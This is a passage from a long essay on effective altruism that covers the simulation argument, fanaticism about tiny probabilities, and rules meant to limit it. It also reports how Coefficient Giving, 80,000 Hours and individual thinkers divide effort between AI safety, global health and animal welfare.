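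This almost exactly offsets the astronomical stakes. Someone might give a one-in-a-billion chance to a future of 10^45 lives and otherwise expect humanity to end soon. Before this adjustment, that chance was worth 10^36 expected lives. But only one in 10^34 of those lives would come as early as ours, so under self-sampling the probability falls to about 10^-43 and the expected value to about 100 lives.

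Cotra sees two opposite implications for donors. The danger of extinction may be greater than we thought, so preventing it deserves more money, or a long future may be out of reach whatever we do, so we should help people now.

#### What each rule costs

Self-sampling has bizarre implications if we change the order of events. Suppose God makes the first ten boxes, lets you see that you are in box 3, and only then tosses the coin to decide whether to make the rest. Under self-sampling, you should still put the odds of heads at a billion to one, even though the coin is fair and he hasn't tossed it yet.

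To apply the rule, we also have to decide who counts as "people". If God had promised to fill ten billion extra boxes with chimpanzees whenever the coin landed heads, then being the human in box 3 would be about equally surprising either way, provided you could have been a chimpanzee. If you couldn't, the odds are still a billion to one. The doomsday argument also depends on whether we could have been aliens or digital minds.

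Self-indication avoids both problems, but it makes us believe too easily in worlds with many observers. In Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" case, physicists have narrowed the options to two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to choose between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Even if they ran the experiment and it favoured the other theory, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, he would still put the odds at about a million to one for the theory with more observers. Cotra noted that similar reasoning would make her infinitely confident that the universe is full of copies of the interview she was giving.

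Carlsmith defends self-indication in his thesis and says we should consider siding with the philosopher. Self-indication is easier to accept for the boxes than for physics, since many people's first thought on waking in a box is to bet on tails.

The choice of rule also helps explain the two answers to Thomas's example. Suppose that, before asking who you are, you give a 90 per cent chance to a world without simulations and 10 per cent to one with 100 simulated people for every real one. Under self-indication, the second world gets extra weight for its extra people, so you end up 91 per cent sure that you are simulated. Under self-sampling, the second world's probability stays at 10 per cent, so your chance of being simulated is 9.9 per cent.

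Neither rule helps a longtermist much. Self-sampling makes a vast future improbable. Self-indication doesn't change its probability, but makes it more likely that we are in one of many simulations and can't affect that future.

### What believers do differently

Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who advises anyone who may be simulated to care less about the future and "live more for today". You might never reach retirement, and your simulation might not include Ethiopia, so you couldn't help the poor there. Hanson imagines a simulation of a single party, where the only people outside the building are the few visible from its windows. Tomasik thinks this possibility gives us only a slight reason to favour people we can see, since civilisations that simulate you and almost nobody else are probably rare.

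In *The termination risks of simulation science* (2020), the philosopher Preston Greene warns that simulators might switch us off if we began running computationally demanding simulations of our own, or if a physics experiment revealed that we are simulated. He therefore doubts that we should build such simulations. If other civilisations draw the same conclusion, there will be fewer simulated worlds that we could be living in.

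Bostrom and Greene also say that creating simulations ourselves should convince us that we are in one. Thomas thinks it may instead be evidence that we are not. If a real world runs 100 simulated worlds, and each of those runs 100 more, only 101 of the 10,101 worlds contain simulations. Finding simulations in your own world would therefore raise the chance that it is the real one from one in 10,101 to one in 101.

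Miller and Turchin's *Our Reality* (2025) proposes that a superintelligence is simulating us to find out what kinds of superintelligence an evolved species tends to build, and that many of the people around us may not be conscious. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both think they are probably simulated, but Musk still builds rockets meant for Mars and Tallinn still funds work on existential risk.

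Being famous may give someone little extra reason to think they are simulated, though some people suspect otherwise because the famous are more interesting to simulate. Carlsmith compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. Suppose each man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that there are few simulations, and a 40 per cent chance that there are a million of everyone and vastly more of Trump. In the second case, a million copies is enough to make even the janitor almost certain that he is simulated. Both men therefore put their overall chance of being simulated at about 40 per cent, and Trump's extra copies barely change his figure.

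Carlsmith thinks the idea that we are living in a simulation tempts otherwise sensible people into a kind of superstition, in which chance meetings look scripted and the world seems to revolve around them. He would be sorry if it made anyone less altruistic, responsible or stable.

### Why others stop

Some people stop here by accepting one of Bostrom's first two alternatives. Others deny that a program could be conscious, which also removes the largest futures from the case for longtermism. A person can also accept a substantial chance of being simulated and conclude that it changes little. Thomas cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that people in a rich enough simulation still have real eyes and real surroundings. If he is right, a child with malaria in such a world is really ill, and a bednet would have protected her.

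Carlsmith told Wiblin and colleagues that he knows of no particular rebuttal to the argument, but he is wary of it because it is new, clever and relies on enormous numbers. He has also seen similar reasoning imply that we are momentary brains assembled by chance. He thinks that someone who may be simulated has good reason to behave as she would want a real person in her position to. If she is real, she lives at a time when she could do an unusual amount of good.

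He calls his broader response "wisdom longtermism". It aims for a wise and capable civilisation that can work out what matters, including whether any of these arguments are sound, and not only for the welfare of a calculable number of future people. This aim still makes sense if we are quite confused about our situation, but it depends on our world lasting long enough for us to have wiser descendants.

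## Does rejecting fanaticism mean rejecting longtermism?

William MacAskill defends strong longtermism but distrusts expected value when the probabilities are minute, and a critic can fairly ask how he reconciles the two. He and Hilary Greaves argue for AI safety by multiplying a small chance by an enormous number of lives, and the devil's argument for his tickets uses the same calculation. If that calculation is a good reason to fund AI safety, it seems an equally good reason to accept the last ticket. Longtermists who deny that it is a reason to accept the ticket need some other reason for putting the far future first. They can't just say that fanaticism is absurd, because many people find strong longtermism absurd too.

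### An express train?

McLaughlin doubts that anyone can meet this demand. He suspects that the train is an express, with no way to get off before the end of the line. In his view, the stops add no new premises, even though they look separate. They all come from treating everyone's interests impartially and giving weight to how many are affected, so a person who accepted this reasoning at one stop has no grounds for rejecting it at the next.

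He relies on a result that Tyler Cowen published in 1996. Suppose that option A is better than option B in every way except, perhaps, the total amount of welfare. B might involve torture and broken promises, for instance, while A involves neither. Now keep adding a little welfare to B and change nothing else. There are two possibilities:

- The extra welfare eventually outweighs everything else, so B becomes the better option despite the torture.
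- Each addition counts for less than the one before, shrinking towards zero so fast that B never catches up.

According to Cowen, this is true of any moral theory that gives welfare some weight and can compare every pair of options. The additions can be barely happy lives, moments of pleasure or slivers of probability, which is why the repugnant conclusion, Pascal's mugging and Sam Atis's button all follow the same pattern. McLaughlin thinks effective altruists can't accept the second possibility, since they insist that scale never stops mattering, which leaves them with the first. Dividing one's confidence among several moral theories and adding up their verdicts leads back to the same problem.

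It would be too quick to conclude from this that every stop is closed. ​

Several steps do add premises. Someone can accept impartial arithmetic and still deny that the universe is infinite, or that her choices matter because of what they reveal about strangers. The argument applies better to the move from strong longtermism to fanaticism, which mainly makes the probabilities smaller and the payoffs bigger. Even there, the second possibility is less drastic than McLaughlin makes it sound. Suppose that *n* happy lives are worth *n*/(*n* + 10^12). Saving a million people is then worth almost exactly a million times as much as saving one, and additional lives add noticeably less value only as the total approaches a trillion. A person with these values cares about scale in nearly every choice a charity faces today, though she has to accept the odd results that any upper limit on value produces.

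McLaughlin himself would give up the assumption that we can compare every pair of options. As we add welfare to B, we reach a point where neither option is better and they aren't equally good either, so we have to use our judgement. He is more than 60 per cent confident that something like this is right. Utilitarian sums would then be a useful model with a limited range, much as Cowen suggested to MacAskill. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if a philosopher proved that his commitments required something terrible, he would "just not do that".

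### Is one in 100,000 a tiny chance?

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They imagine a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 will die. Surely it is at least permissible to save the thousand.

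Part of their reply is that rejecting fanaticism means accepting the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas described. They say research on the alternatives is too new to settle the question, but early results suggest that this timidity is too serious a drawback to accept. This may reassure people who are undecided about fanaticism, but it doesn't help someone who is sure that fanaticism is wrong and wants to know whether she can still be a longtermist.

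Their other reply, which is more useful to her, compares AI safety work to wearing a seat belt. We don't call drivers fanatics for wearing one to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is at least ten times as high.

The comparison shows that we shouldn't ignore a chance of this size. But wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas the billion dollars could save about 250,000 people from malaria. So the fact that drivers wear seat belts doesn't show whether a 1 in 100,000 chance is worth giving up that much.

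Most donors also have far less than a billion dollars. At the same rate, a gift of $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe. The closest everyday precaution Greaves and MacAskill find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. They admit that people may wear seat belts for other reasons. They are inclined to trust our intuitions about what society should do and distrust those about very low probabilities.

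Joe Carlsmith finds this unsatisfying. In *A stranger priority?*, he points out that effective altruists often focus on individual decisions in other contexts. He also objects that nobody has given a principled way to tell an acceptably small probability from one that is too small, and he suspects any such line would be arbitrary.

### Small probabilities and small differences

Tarsney thinks that talk of tiny probabilities misdescribes the longtermist's choice. He compares two gambles, which are easier to follow with numbers filled in. In the first, you can have a sure gain of 1 or a two-in-a-million chance of a million:

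| Remote chance | Probability 99.9998% | Probability 0.0002% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure gain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2 |

In the second, you have roughly an even chance of the million whatever you do:

| Small shift | Probability 49.9999% | Probability 50.0001% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure gain | 1,000,001 | 1 | 500,000 |
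| Shift the odds | 0 | 1,000,000 | 500,001 |

Here the sure gain adds 1 to whatever else you get. If you give it up, the million moves from the slightly less likely column to the slightly more likely one, which raises your chance of getting it by two in a million. In both gambles, you give up a sure gain of 1 to make the million more likely by the same amount, and your expected value rises by 1, but no outcome in the second gamble is improbable.

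Voting is like the second gamble. If you stay at home and watch television, you enjoy the programme whoever wins, but you give up the chance to make your candidate slightly more likely to win. Spending money to prevent extinction has the same structure. Giving that money to poor families instead would make the world a little better whether or not humanity survives, but it would give up a slight reduction in the risk of extinction.

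Tarsney suggests that we speak of tiny probabilities here because we think about the difference we make, when we should care about how things turn out. Even the chance of making a difference may not be small. If history is sensitive enough to small changes, any action could have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one, and only the gap between those chances would be tiny.

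This is a good answer to people who compare longtermists with the victim of Pascal's mugger. The mugger's story is almost certainly false, but humanity's survival and its extinction are both realistic possibilities. However, the answer creates a problem for longtermists who want to reject fanaticism, because the usual rules against fanaticism apply only to remote possibilities.

### What the usual rules let through

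One rule meant to avoid fanaticism is to ignore the best and worst 0.01 per cent of outcomes. If humanity has a 50 per cent chance of dying out soon and a donation would lower this by one in a million, the change falls in the middle of the range, where nothing is ignored. Someone who follows the rule will therefore value the donation just as a person who maximises expected value would. But she will still be fanatical in practice, because she will also give up any sure good for a one-in-10^100 shift in the odds if the better outcome is good enough.

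A ceiling on value can even strengthen the case for preventing extinction. Use the formula *n*/(*n* + 10^12) again, where *n* is now the number of lives from today onwards. Suppose that extinction would leave 10^10 lives and survival would bring 10^14, that the risk is 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion lowers it by 1 in 100,000 or else saves 250,000 people with bednets:

- Value of AI safety: about 9.8 × 10^-6
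- Value of bednets: about 2.7 × 10^-10

With the ceiling, AI safety comes out about 36,000 times better than bednets, compared with 4,000 times when every life counts equally. This is because humanity will probably survive, and in that case the world will be so close to the ceiling that 250,000 more lives add almost nothing. Tarsney makes the same general point that if you think a very good future is likely anyway, a ceiling may lead you to prefer a tiny cut in the risk of extinction to a sure benefit. Bednets do better if humanity's prospects are worse and the ceiling is lower. They come out slightly ahead with a 50 per cent risk of extinction and a billion instead of a trillion in the formula.

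Tarsney describes one rule that does exclude small shifts, which he calls quantile discounting. Someone following it lines up each option's possible results from worst to best and compares them point by point, the worst with the worst, the median with the median, and so on. They choose the option that is better at almost every point, however much better the other is at the rest. This rule always favours a sure improvement over a small enough cut in the risk of extinction, at any level of risk. But someone who follows it will accept every trade on Tarsney's wheel of fortune, and so have circular preferences.

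### How much depends on unlikely futures?

Longtermists may also rely on futures that really are improbable. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to make humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. That benefit lasts until something cancels it, such as a later catastrophe that destroys us anyway, or the rise of another civilisation that would have taken our place. If humanity stays on Earth, the benefit is roughly

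*p* × *v* / *r*

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival, *v* is the value of a year of civilisation and *r* is the yearly rate of cancelling events. (When *r* is very small, the benefit is lower than this, because Tarsney assumes that the Earth stays habitable for only 500 million years.)

He chooses figures that are unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that if everyone alive worked only on survival for a thousand years, the chance of success would rise by one percentage point. The share of that work that $1 million could buy gives a *p* of 2 × 10^-14. With *v* at six billion years of healthy life, spending on survival beats spending on health only if cancelling events happen less than about once every 80 million years. If our descendants settle the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, the value of civilisation grows roughly with the cube of time, and one event every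 7,400 years is rare enough.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about these assumptions. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that we settle space and, if we do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events happen at most once in a million years. Spending on survival is then worth at least 47 times as much as spending on health. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that each star will power computers full of happy minds raises the ratio to more than 100 billion.

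So longtermism does very well in the model, but only because of futures to which Tarsney gives a chance of one in a million or less. Someone who ignores the best 0.001 per cent of results would leave those futures out and, on his cautious figures, should fund public health. Once we include the small chance that the money makes any difference, he thinks the advantage of a typical longtermist project could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10^-18 or lower. A reader with more optimistic estimates might have to ignore probabilities as high as 10^-8, or even higher, before public health became the better choice. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too literally.

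The result depends heavily on *p*. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what AI safety spending achieves implies a *p* of 10^-8 for $1 million, 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. With that value and one cancelling event every thousand years, the formula gives 60,000 years of healthy life for spending on survival, six times as many as for spending on health. This requires neither space travel nor digital minds. So whether longtermists have to rely on improbable futures is partly a factual question about how much good their projects do, and the evidence on that is poor.

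### One donor or everyone together?

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that even people who treat very small probabilities as zero should be longtermists. Ignoring such probabilities could undermine longtermism if the danger or a long future were too unlikely to count, or if nobody's contribution made enough difference.

On most published estimates, AI risk is easily likely enough to matter even to someone who ignores tiny probabilities. It is less clear that a long future is. A future of 10^14 lives requires humanity to last about a million years, and with a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of that is roughly 1 in 10^434. A pessimist who ignores tiny probabilities therefore has to ignore the long future too, unless she gives some real weight to the possibility that the extinction risk will pass.

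The effect of ignoring small probabilities depends on whether we measure each person's contribution separately or everyone's together. Suppose 100,000 people each have $10,000 to give, and each ignores any chance below one in a million. Each gift alone has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe, so none of them gives to AI safety. Together, the gifts would total $1 billion and have a one-in-100,000 chance, well above the threshold. If each donor applies the rule alone, they will all turn down something they should accept as a group.

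This is a good reason to apply a threshold to what people do together, as we usually do when we think about voting and pollution. A group threshold still doesn't oblige anyone to pay the mugger. If a million people each pay a different mugger whose story has one chance in 10^20 of being true, the chance that any of them achieves anything is still only about one in 10^14. A harder question is which acts belong together. A donor could group her gift with this year's donations to AI safety, or with everything humanity will ever do to survive, and different groupings can give different answers. The same question arises when one person makes a series of choices. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* responds to the devil's tickets, an objection to ignoring small probabilities, by applying the rule to the whole series of trades as well as to each trade.

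### Which steps survive?

Each of the main rules against fanaticism treats the steps differently. The table assumes these versions:

- **Threshold:** ignore the best and worst one-in-a-million results, and count everyone's contributions together.
- **Ceiling:** value levels off at around a trillion happy lives, and there is a similar floor for suffering.
- **Incomplete preferences:** nobody has to prefer a sure gain to a minute chance of something far better, or the other way round.

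| Step | Threshold | Ceiling | Incomplete preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk matters for people alive today | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The far future is a key priority | Survives if a long future is likely enough | Survives | Survives |
| The far future comes first | Survives if safety work is effective or settling space is likely enough | Can survive, but astronomical numbers add little | Permitted, not required |
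| Astronomical suffering comes before extinction | Survives if terrible futures are likely enough | Weaker, because the badness has a limit | Permitted, not required |
| Fanaticism | Fails for remote chances but not for small shifts | Fails for remote chances but not for all small shifts | Fails as a requirement |
| Infinite stakes outweigh finite ones | Survives if infinite effects are likely enough | Fails | Fails as a requirement |
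| Distant copies should guide our choices | Survives if evidential decision theory is likely enough | Mostly fails, because a universe that full may be near its ceiling or floor already | Permitted, not required |
| We probably live in a simulation | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

A person can reject fanaticism and remain a longtermist, but none of the rules lets them accept strong longtermism while rejecting every step after it. A probability threshold rules out Pascal's mugging, but it can still allow arguments from infinite stakes and distant copies. A ceiling on value is better at blocking the later steps. But under the ceiling in the table, a future with 10^45 lives is only about 1 per cent better than one with 10^14, so longtermists who accept it can no longer base their case on the number of people who could live across the galaxy.

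Under Tarsney's preferred option, incomplete preferences, someone can rationally devote her life to reducing a small risk of extinction. But she can't claim, as strong longtermists usually do, that everyone else ought to do the same. This position seems the most believable of the three, partly because it avoids both circular preferences and an arbitrary cut-off, though it gives people less guidance than many of them wanted from the theory.

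### Welfare longtermism and wisdom longtermism

In *A stranger priority?*, Carlsmith criticizes longtermists for not following strange arguments far enough by their own standards, whereas critics usually accuse them of following such arguments too far. The simple case for strong longtermism assumes a vast but finite future that we can affect. The later steps cast doubt on that assumption, because we may be in a simulation with no far future, and infinite stakes may outweigh finite ones.

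Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, uses infinity more directly. Any act has some chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects that nobody can predict, and he argues that these swamp any finite effects when we calculate expected value. He concludes that we aren't justified in believing that anything we do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion years or more from now. Tarsney and Wilkinson would leave such effects out of the comparison, but only if those effects are equally likely whatever we do.

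Carlsmith still thinks the far future matters. He contrasts his wisdom longtermism, which aims for a civilisation wise enough to work out what matters, with welfare longtermism, which focuses on the welfare of a finite number of future people. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he treats the welfare of future people as a lower bound on what is at stake, since a wiser civilisation might discover something that matters even more.

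The two views can recommend different things. On a simple welfare view, a 0.00001 per cent chance of settling a billion galaxies is worth 100 times as much as settling one galaxy for certain. Carlsmith thinks people who want our descendants to work out what to do about infinite stakes should be less willing to gamble like this. A civilisation with one galaxy might have all it needs to think these questions through, and a billion galaxies might not make it much wiser. Wisdom longtermists can therefore turn down some fanatical gambles without a special rule about small probabilities. They still have to judge which actions now would lead to a wiser civilisation, and anyone who feels clueless about future people's welfare may feel just as clueless about their wisdom.

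Another of Carlsmith's reasons for not picking a single stop is that common sense already contains a good deal of philosophy, so the line has no clear beginning. He notes that many longtermists are already slow to act on strange arguments alone, since they favour work such as preventing pandemics and great-power wars, which also looks good to people who care mainly about the present.

He admits that this caution has dangers too, because some strange conclusions are true, and people who wait until they feel comfortable with them may act too late.

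## Where do people and institutions stop in practice?

The largest funder in effective altruism, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), has never picked a single stop. It gives away money mainly on behalf of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it funds malaria nets, campaigns to get hens out of cages and research on how to control AI. The nets would be hard to justify for a consistent strong longtermist, and the research for someone who trusts only proven charities.

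### Dividing the money among worldviews

The foundation calls this policy worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among several credible moral outlooks instead of giving everything to the one with the highest expected value. Holden Karnofsky set it out in 2016. He wanted to put substantial money behind each outlook that the foundation found highly plausible, partly because a large funder that spends everything on one cause gets less and less for its money.

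Karnofsky had started cautiously, founding GiveWell with his colleague Elie Hassenfeld to find charities whose work was proven, cost-effective and able to grow. In The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021), he tells Ezra Klein how his approach widened once he was advising a couple with a fortune to give away. He studied what big foundations had achieved and found that some of their greatest successes would have looked unpromising beforehand. The Rockefeller Foundation's research on Mexican crops helped start the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives, but Karnofsky doubts he would have expected much from the research. He came to favour "hits-based giving", in which an occasional huge success makes up for many failures. This is expected-value reasoning, but the odds are good enough that a funder can hope to see some bets succeed. Even so, he was finding it surprisingly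 hard to beat GiveWell's top charities.

Someone also has to decide which worldviews get a share of the money. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, the interviewer asked Cotra which ones had nearly been included. She could imagine making room for economic growth. She also felt drawn to improving democracy at home, but thought it would probably be left out, because its appeal to her didn't come from expecting the calculations to favour it. The foundation has since set aside money for growth, launching one fund in 2025 for growth and scientific progress, which also works on American housing policy, and another that year for growth in poorer countries.

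### Where the money goes

AI has grown fastest, as the commitments in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) show:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million, with the year unfinished |

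In August 2026, the foundation committed $352 million to this AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new organisation called Resolution.

Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the hurry. It thinks AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within a few years. It also expects a large increase in donations and wants organisations to be big enough to use them well. Neither reason depends on how many people might live in the Milky Way in the future.

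The chief executive, Alexander Berger, changed his mind about AI for similar reasons. He spent most of his time at the foundation on global health and related causes, and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He explains in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he kept half expecting progress to slow, but people who predicted rapid progress were repeatedly more accurate than he was. In March 2026 he still warned that spending on AI might not rise dramatically that year.

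Funding for global health has grown too. GiveWell announced that the foundation would set aside $175 million for its recommendations in 2026, and the foundation raised that to $1 billion in July. In November, it committed another $3.5 billion for 2027–2028, which brought the three-year total to $4.5 billion, including $2 billion to expand GiveWell's work on malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Committed money takes time to go out. By the end of November, the foundation had funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations for 2026.

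The amount that goes to animals is harder to determine, because Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) gives one figure, over $400 million, for people and farm animals together. AI and biosecurity received $416 million in the same year. These figures don't cover all of the foundation's giving, which was over $1 billion, but they suggest that neither side had displaced the other.

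Berger describes the usual aim as making an extra dollar do about as much good in one fund as in any other. This is harder to apply between worldviews than within one, because someone who counts 10^14 future lives and someone who counts only the living disagree about how much good a dollar does. He acknowledges that the foundation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Growing budgets make those decisions less painful for now. If budgets shrank, the foundation's choices would show more clearly how committed it is to each worldview.

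Money from the AI boom is also reaching other causes. Lewis Bollard, who runs the foundation's farm animal programme, reports in *The AI Windfall* (2026) that people newly rich from the AI industry had already given tens of millions of dollars that year to help factory-farmed animals. The foundation has pledged future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to buy malaria nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

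### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

A foundation can fund both nets and AI research, but most people have only one career at a time. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good through their work, used to promote a range of causes. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. Such AI could do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. The main reason it gave was that its staff had come to think such systems could plausibly exist by 2030, much sooner than most of them had expected five years earlier. It kept its older material on other causes online.

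One critic within the movement complained that 80,000 Hours was in effect treating the question of what does the most good as settled. The critic argued that some people might do more good by helping animals, because they care about them and are good at the work, and that a key assumption behind the focus on AI could be wrong. The critic had also noticed former effective altruists describing themselves simply as people who work on AI safety, and feared they would lose sight of what the work was for.

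That fear may be justified, but the change also fits the point that concern about AI doesn't depend on the later steps. Someone who took up AI safety because of the far future may stop believing in longtermism and still do the same job for the sake of people alive today.

### What members of the movement say

The research group Rethink Priorities asks effective altruists to rate causes on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being a top priority. Roughly 1,850 people took part in the 2024 survey. According to the group's digest, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, AI risk and global health remained at the top, and animal welfare joined them in the top tier.

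In 2015, global health was rated clearly higher than other causes. Ratings for most causes then rose until 2020 and diverged afterwards. Since 2022, only AI and animal welfare have risen. Ratings for nuclear security and existential risks from other sources have fallen since 2020, and those for climate change and mental health have dropped to their lowest so far.

Concern about AI and animals rose, with most of the concern for animals being about those alive now, while concern about other existential risks fell. If members were simply accepting more of the steps, you might expect concern about those other risks to rise too, since a longtermist has much the same reason to worry about all of them. News about AI seems a likelier explanation for the growing concern about it than increased faith in astronomical numbers.

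Respondents can rate several causes highly, so the ratings don't show how many people would choose each one as their top priority. They also don't show why people gave the ratings they did. A person may give AI the top rating because she wants her children to survive, because she wants the galaxy to be full of happy minds, or because she fears it will be full of miserable ones.

In an earlier survey, people who were more involved in the movement rated longtermist causes higher. The arguments may persuade people over time, or those who find them unconvincing may leave and stop answering surveys. The researchers also compared answers from one survey with actual spending and found that funders gave less to farm animals and more to global poverty than respondents would have.

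### How individuals stop

In 2015, Scott Alexander thought that either animals don't count morally or there are so many of them that they should outweigh every other concern. It would be a strange coincidence if the correct weight for a chicken were exactly the one that justified spending some money on chickens and some on people. He didn't have an answer, so for the sake of his sanity he decided to "safeword out" of the whole line of reasoning, though he worried that this left him with a series of unprincipled exceptions. Opting out this way protects him from anyone who argues better than he does, but it would also have protected a comfortable slave-owner from a good argument for abolition.

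William MacAskill stops by making a weaker claim. In a 2021 paper, he and Hilary Greaves argued that the far future should come first in our most important decisions. *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book for general readers, defends only the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many of the dangers it discusses, such as engineered pandemics and war between great powers, are likely enough to worry someone who ignores one-in-a-trillion chances. A reader can accept the book's main conclusion and still donate to bednet charities, which is harder to justify if they accept the 2021 paper.

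Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the case of the mugger, stops when the probability is too small. He has long rejected Pascal's wager in all its forms, because he thinks anyone who plans a life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. He is still among the most alarmed people in the debate about AI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book about superhuman AI whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a fair summary of their view. Many people think his probabilities are far too high, but his alarm doesn't rely on tiny ones.

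Joe Carlsmith needs much less conviction to study an idea than to act on it. He has written at length about infinite worlds, simulations and distant copies of himself, but he presumably didn't choose his jobs based on the strangest arguments. At Open Philanthropy, one of his main projects was a report on whether AI systems would seek power over humans, and in 2025 he left for the AI company Anthropic.

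Sam Bankman-Fried is the best-known example of someone who didn't stop. He told Tyler Cowen that he would keep playing double or nothing with the world.

#### Someone who came back

Another effective altruist has described going a long way down the line and then returning. He had concluded that the best possible future was one where an AI filled the universe, as fast as it could, with a uniform substance that felt extreme bliss. He pictured tiny chips running minds just complex enough to feel it, which would leave computing power for more of them. Since so much was at stake, he decided his goal in life should be to make this future more likely.

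Then he did nothing about it. When he asked himself why he was putting it off, he realised that he found the prospect sad and worrying, not exciting. He had thought of himself as an almost pure utilitarian, and had inferred from the theory what he must want. He now thinks the theory describes his values well in most situations, but not in this one. He still works out what utilitarianism recommends, but then asks himself whether he really wants it.

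His story shows that someone can sincerely accept every step of an argument and still be wrong about his own values, and that reluctance to act may be the first sign of the mistake. It isn't evidence that a universe full of bliss would be bad, and a reader who replied to him rather liked the idea. He admitted that he had once stayed on the train longer partly because he enjoyed being a contrarian. He also thinks it's arbitrary how many of our moral intuitions we choose to trust, so he doesn't claim to have found the right place to get off.

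### A share for every credible outlook

In June 2026 Richard Yetter Chappell tried to give this sort of moderation a principled basis. He thinks Alexander's refusal was a pretty good response but lacked a theory. He doesn't want people to accept every argument they can't refute, because anyone cleverer could then exploit them. But he also doesn't want them to always side with common sense, because that would have meant going along with slavery.

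Chappell considers two ways of handling doubt about ethics. One is to weight each outlook by its credibility and add up the results. This may suit perfect reasoners, but it can direct all resources to an outlook with astronomical stakes. He prefers to imagine dividing resources among agents, one for each credible outlook, roughly in proportion to its credibility. One agent might fund work on shrimp welfare, another work on the far future, and another the most reliable ways of helping people today. If you have $1 million to give and find an outlook 1 per cent credible, its agent gets about $10,000, whether that agent expects to save a thousand lives or 10^45.

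This also limits the damage if an outlook that deserved no share gets one. The mugger shouldn't get even 1 per cent, because he offers no good reason to believe his story, but Chappell has no formula for deciding which speculations are credible and leaves that to judgement. He doesn't think every individual has to diversify, since someone who donates only to shrimp welfare may be correcting for almost everyone else's neglect of it.

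#### Arguments that license harm

Chappell is open to speculative arguments that widen our concerns or protect us against more kinds of disaster, but he would only discuss, and not act on, those that narrow our options or expose us to catastrophe. His examples of the second kind include arguments for double-or-nothing bets with the world, putting people into machines that feed them pleasant experiences, stealing to give to charity, and assassination.

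He gives the practical reason that people are usually wrong when they calculate that breaking an ordinary moral rule will do more good than harm. Often they are wrong because they wanted to break the rule anyway, and they can't detect the error themselves. He suggests asking whether the case is a real exception by common-sense standards, such as lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.

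Some philosophers think the answer is to believe in moral rules for their own sake. Chappell replies that nearly everyone who does so also allows people to break the rules when enough is at stake, and these arguments involve enormous stakes. He would rather people accepted the empirical claim that violence would set back their cause. For the same reason, he rejects the accusation that calling AI an existential risk incites attacks on the heads of AI companies. This is sensible, but it makes the safeguard depend on a prediction about consequences, and zealots are especially likely to think their own case is an exception.

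It can also be hard to distinguish widening our concerns from permitting harm. Holding back superintelligence for decades would protect against extinction, but in some of Nick Bostrom's models it would also deprive many living people of the chance of a far longer life. Whether such a policy seems protective or restrictive depends partly on whose interests one considers.

Chappell also wants people to feel free to believe something without acting on it. He has noticed that students reason worst about charity and meat-eating, where they feel they have to defend what they already do. He would rather they said they don't do as much as they should and put it on a list of things to improve. One reader was reminded of Descartes, who decided to leave his moral conduct as it was while he examined what he could know for certain. The reader added that people eventually have to resolve the tension between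 what they believe and what they do.

#### Does maximising already spread the money?

Another reader objected that you don't need imaginary agents to get a varied portfolio. The best projects in any cause get funded first, so each extra dollar achieves less, and a donor who simply maximises will move on to the next cause when the returns drop far enough.

How much variety this produces depends on how far apart the causes are. Suppose that the good done in each cause grows with the square root of the money spent, so that four times the money does twice as much good. A donor has $100 million to divide between AI safety and bednets:

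| Good done by AI safety, compared with the same sum spent on bednets | Amount for AI safety | Amount for bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | $80 million | $20 million |
| 100 times as much | Nearly everything | About $10,000 |
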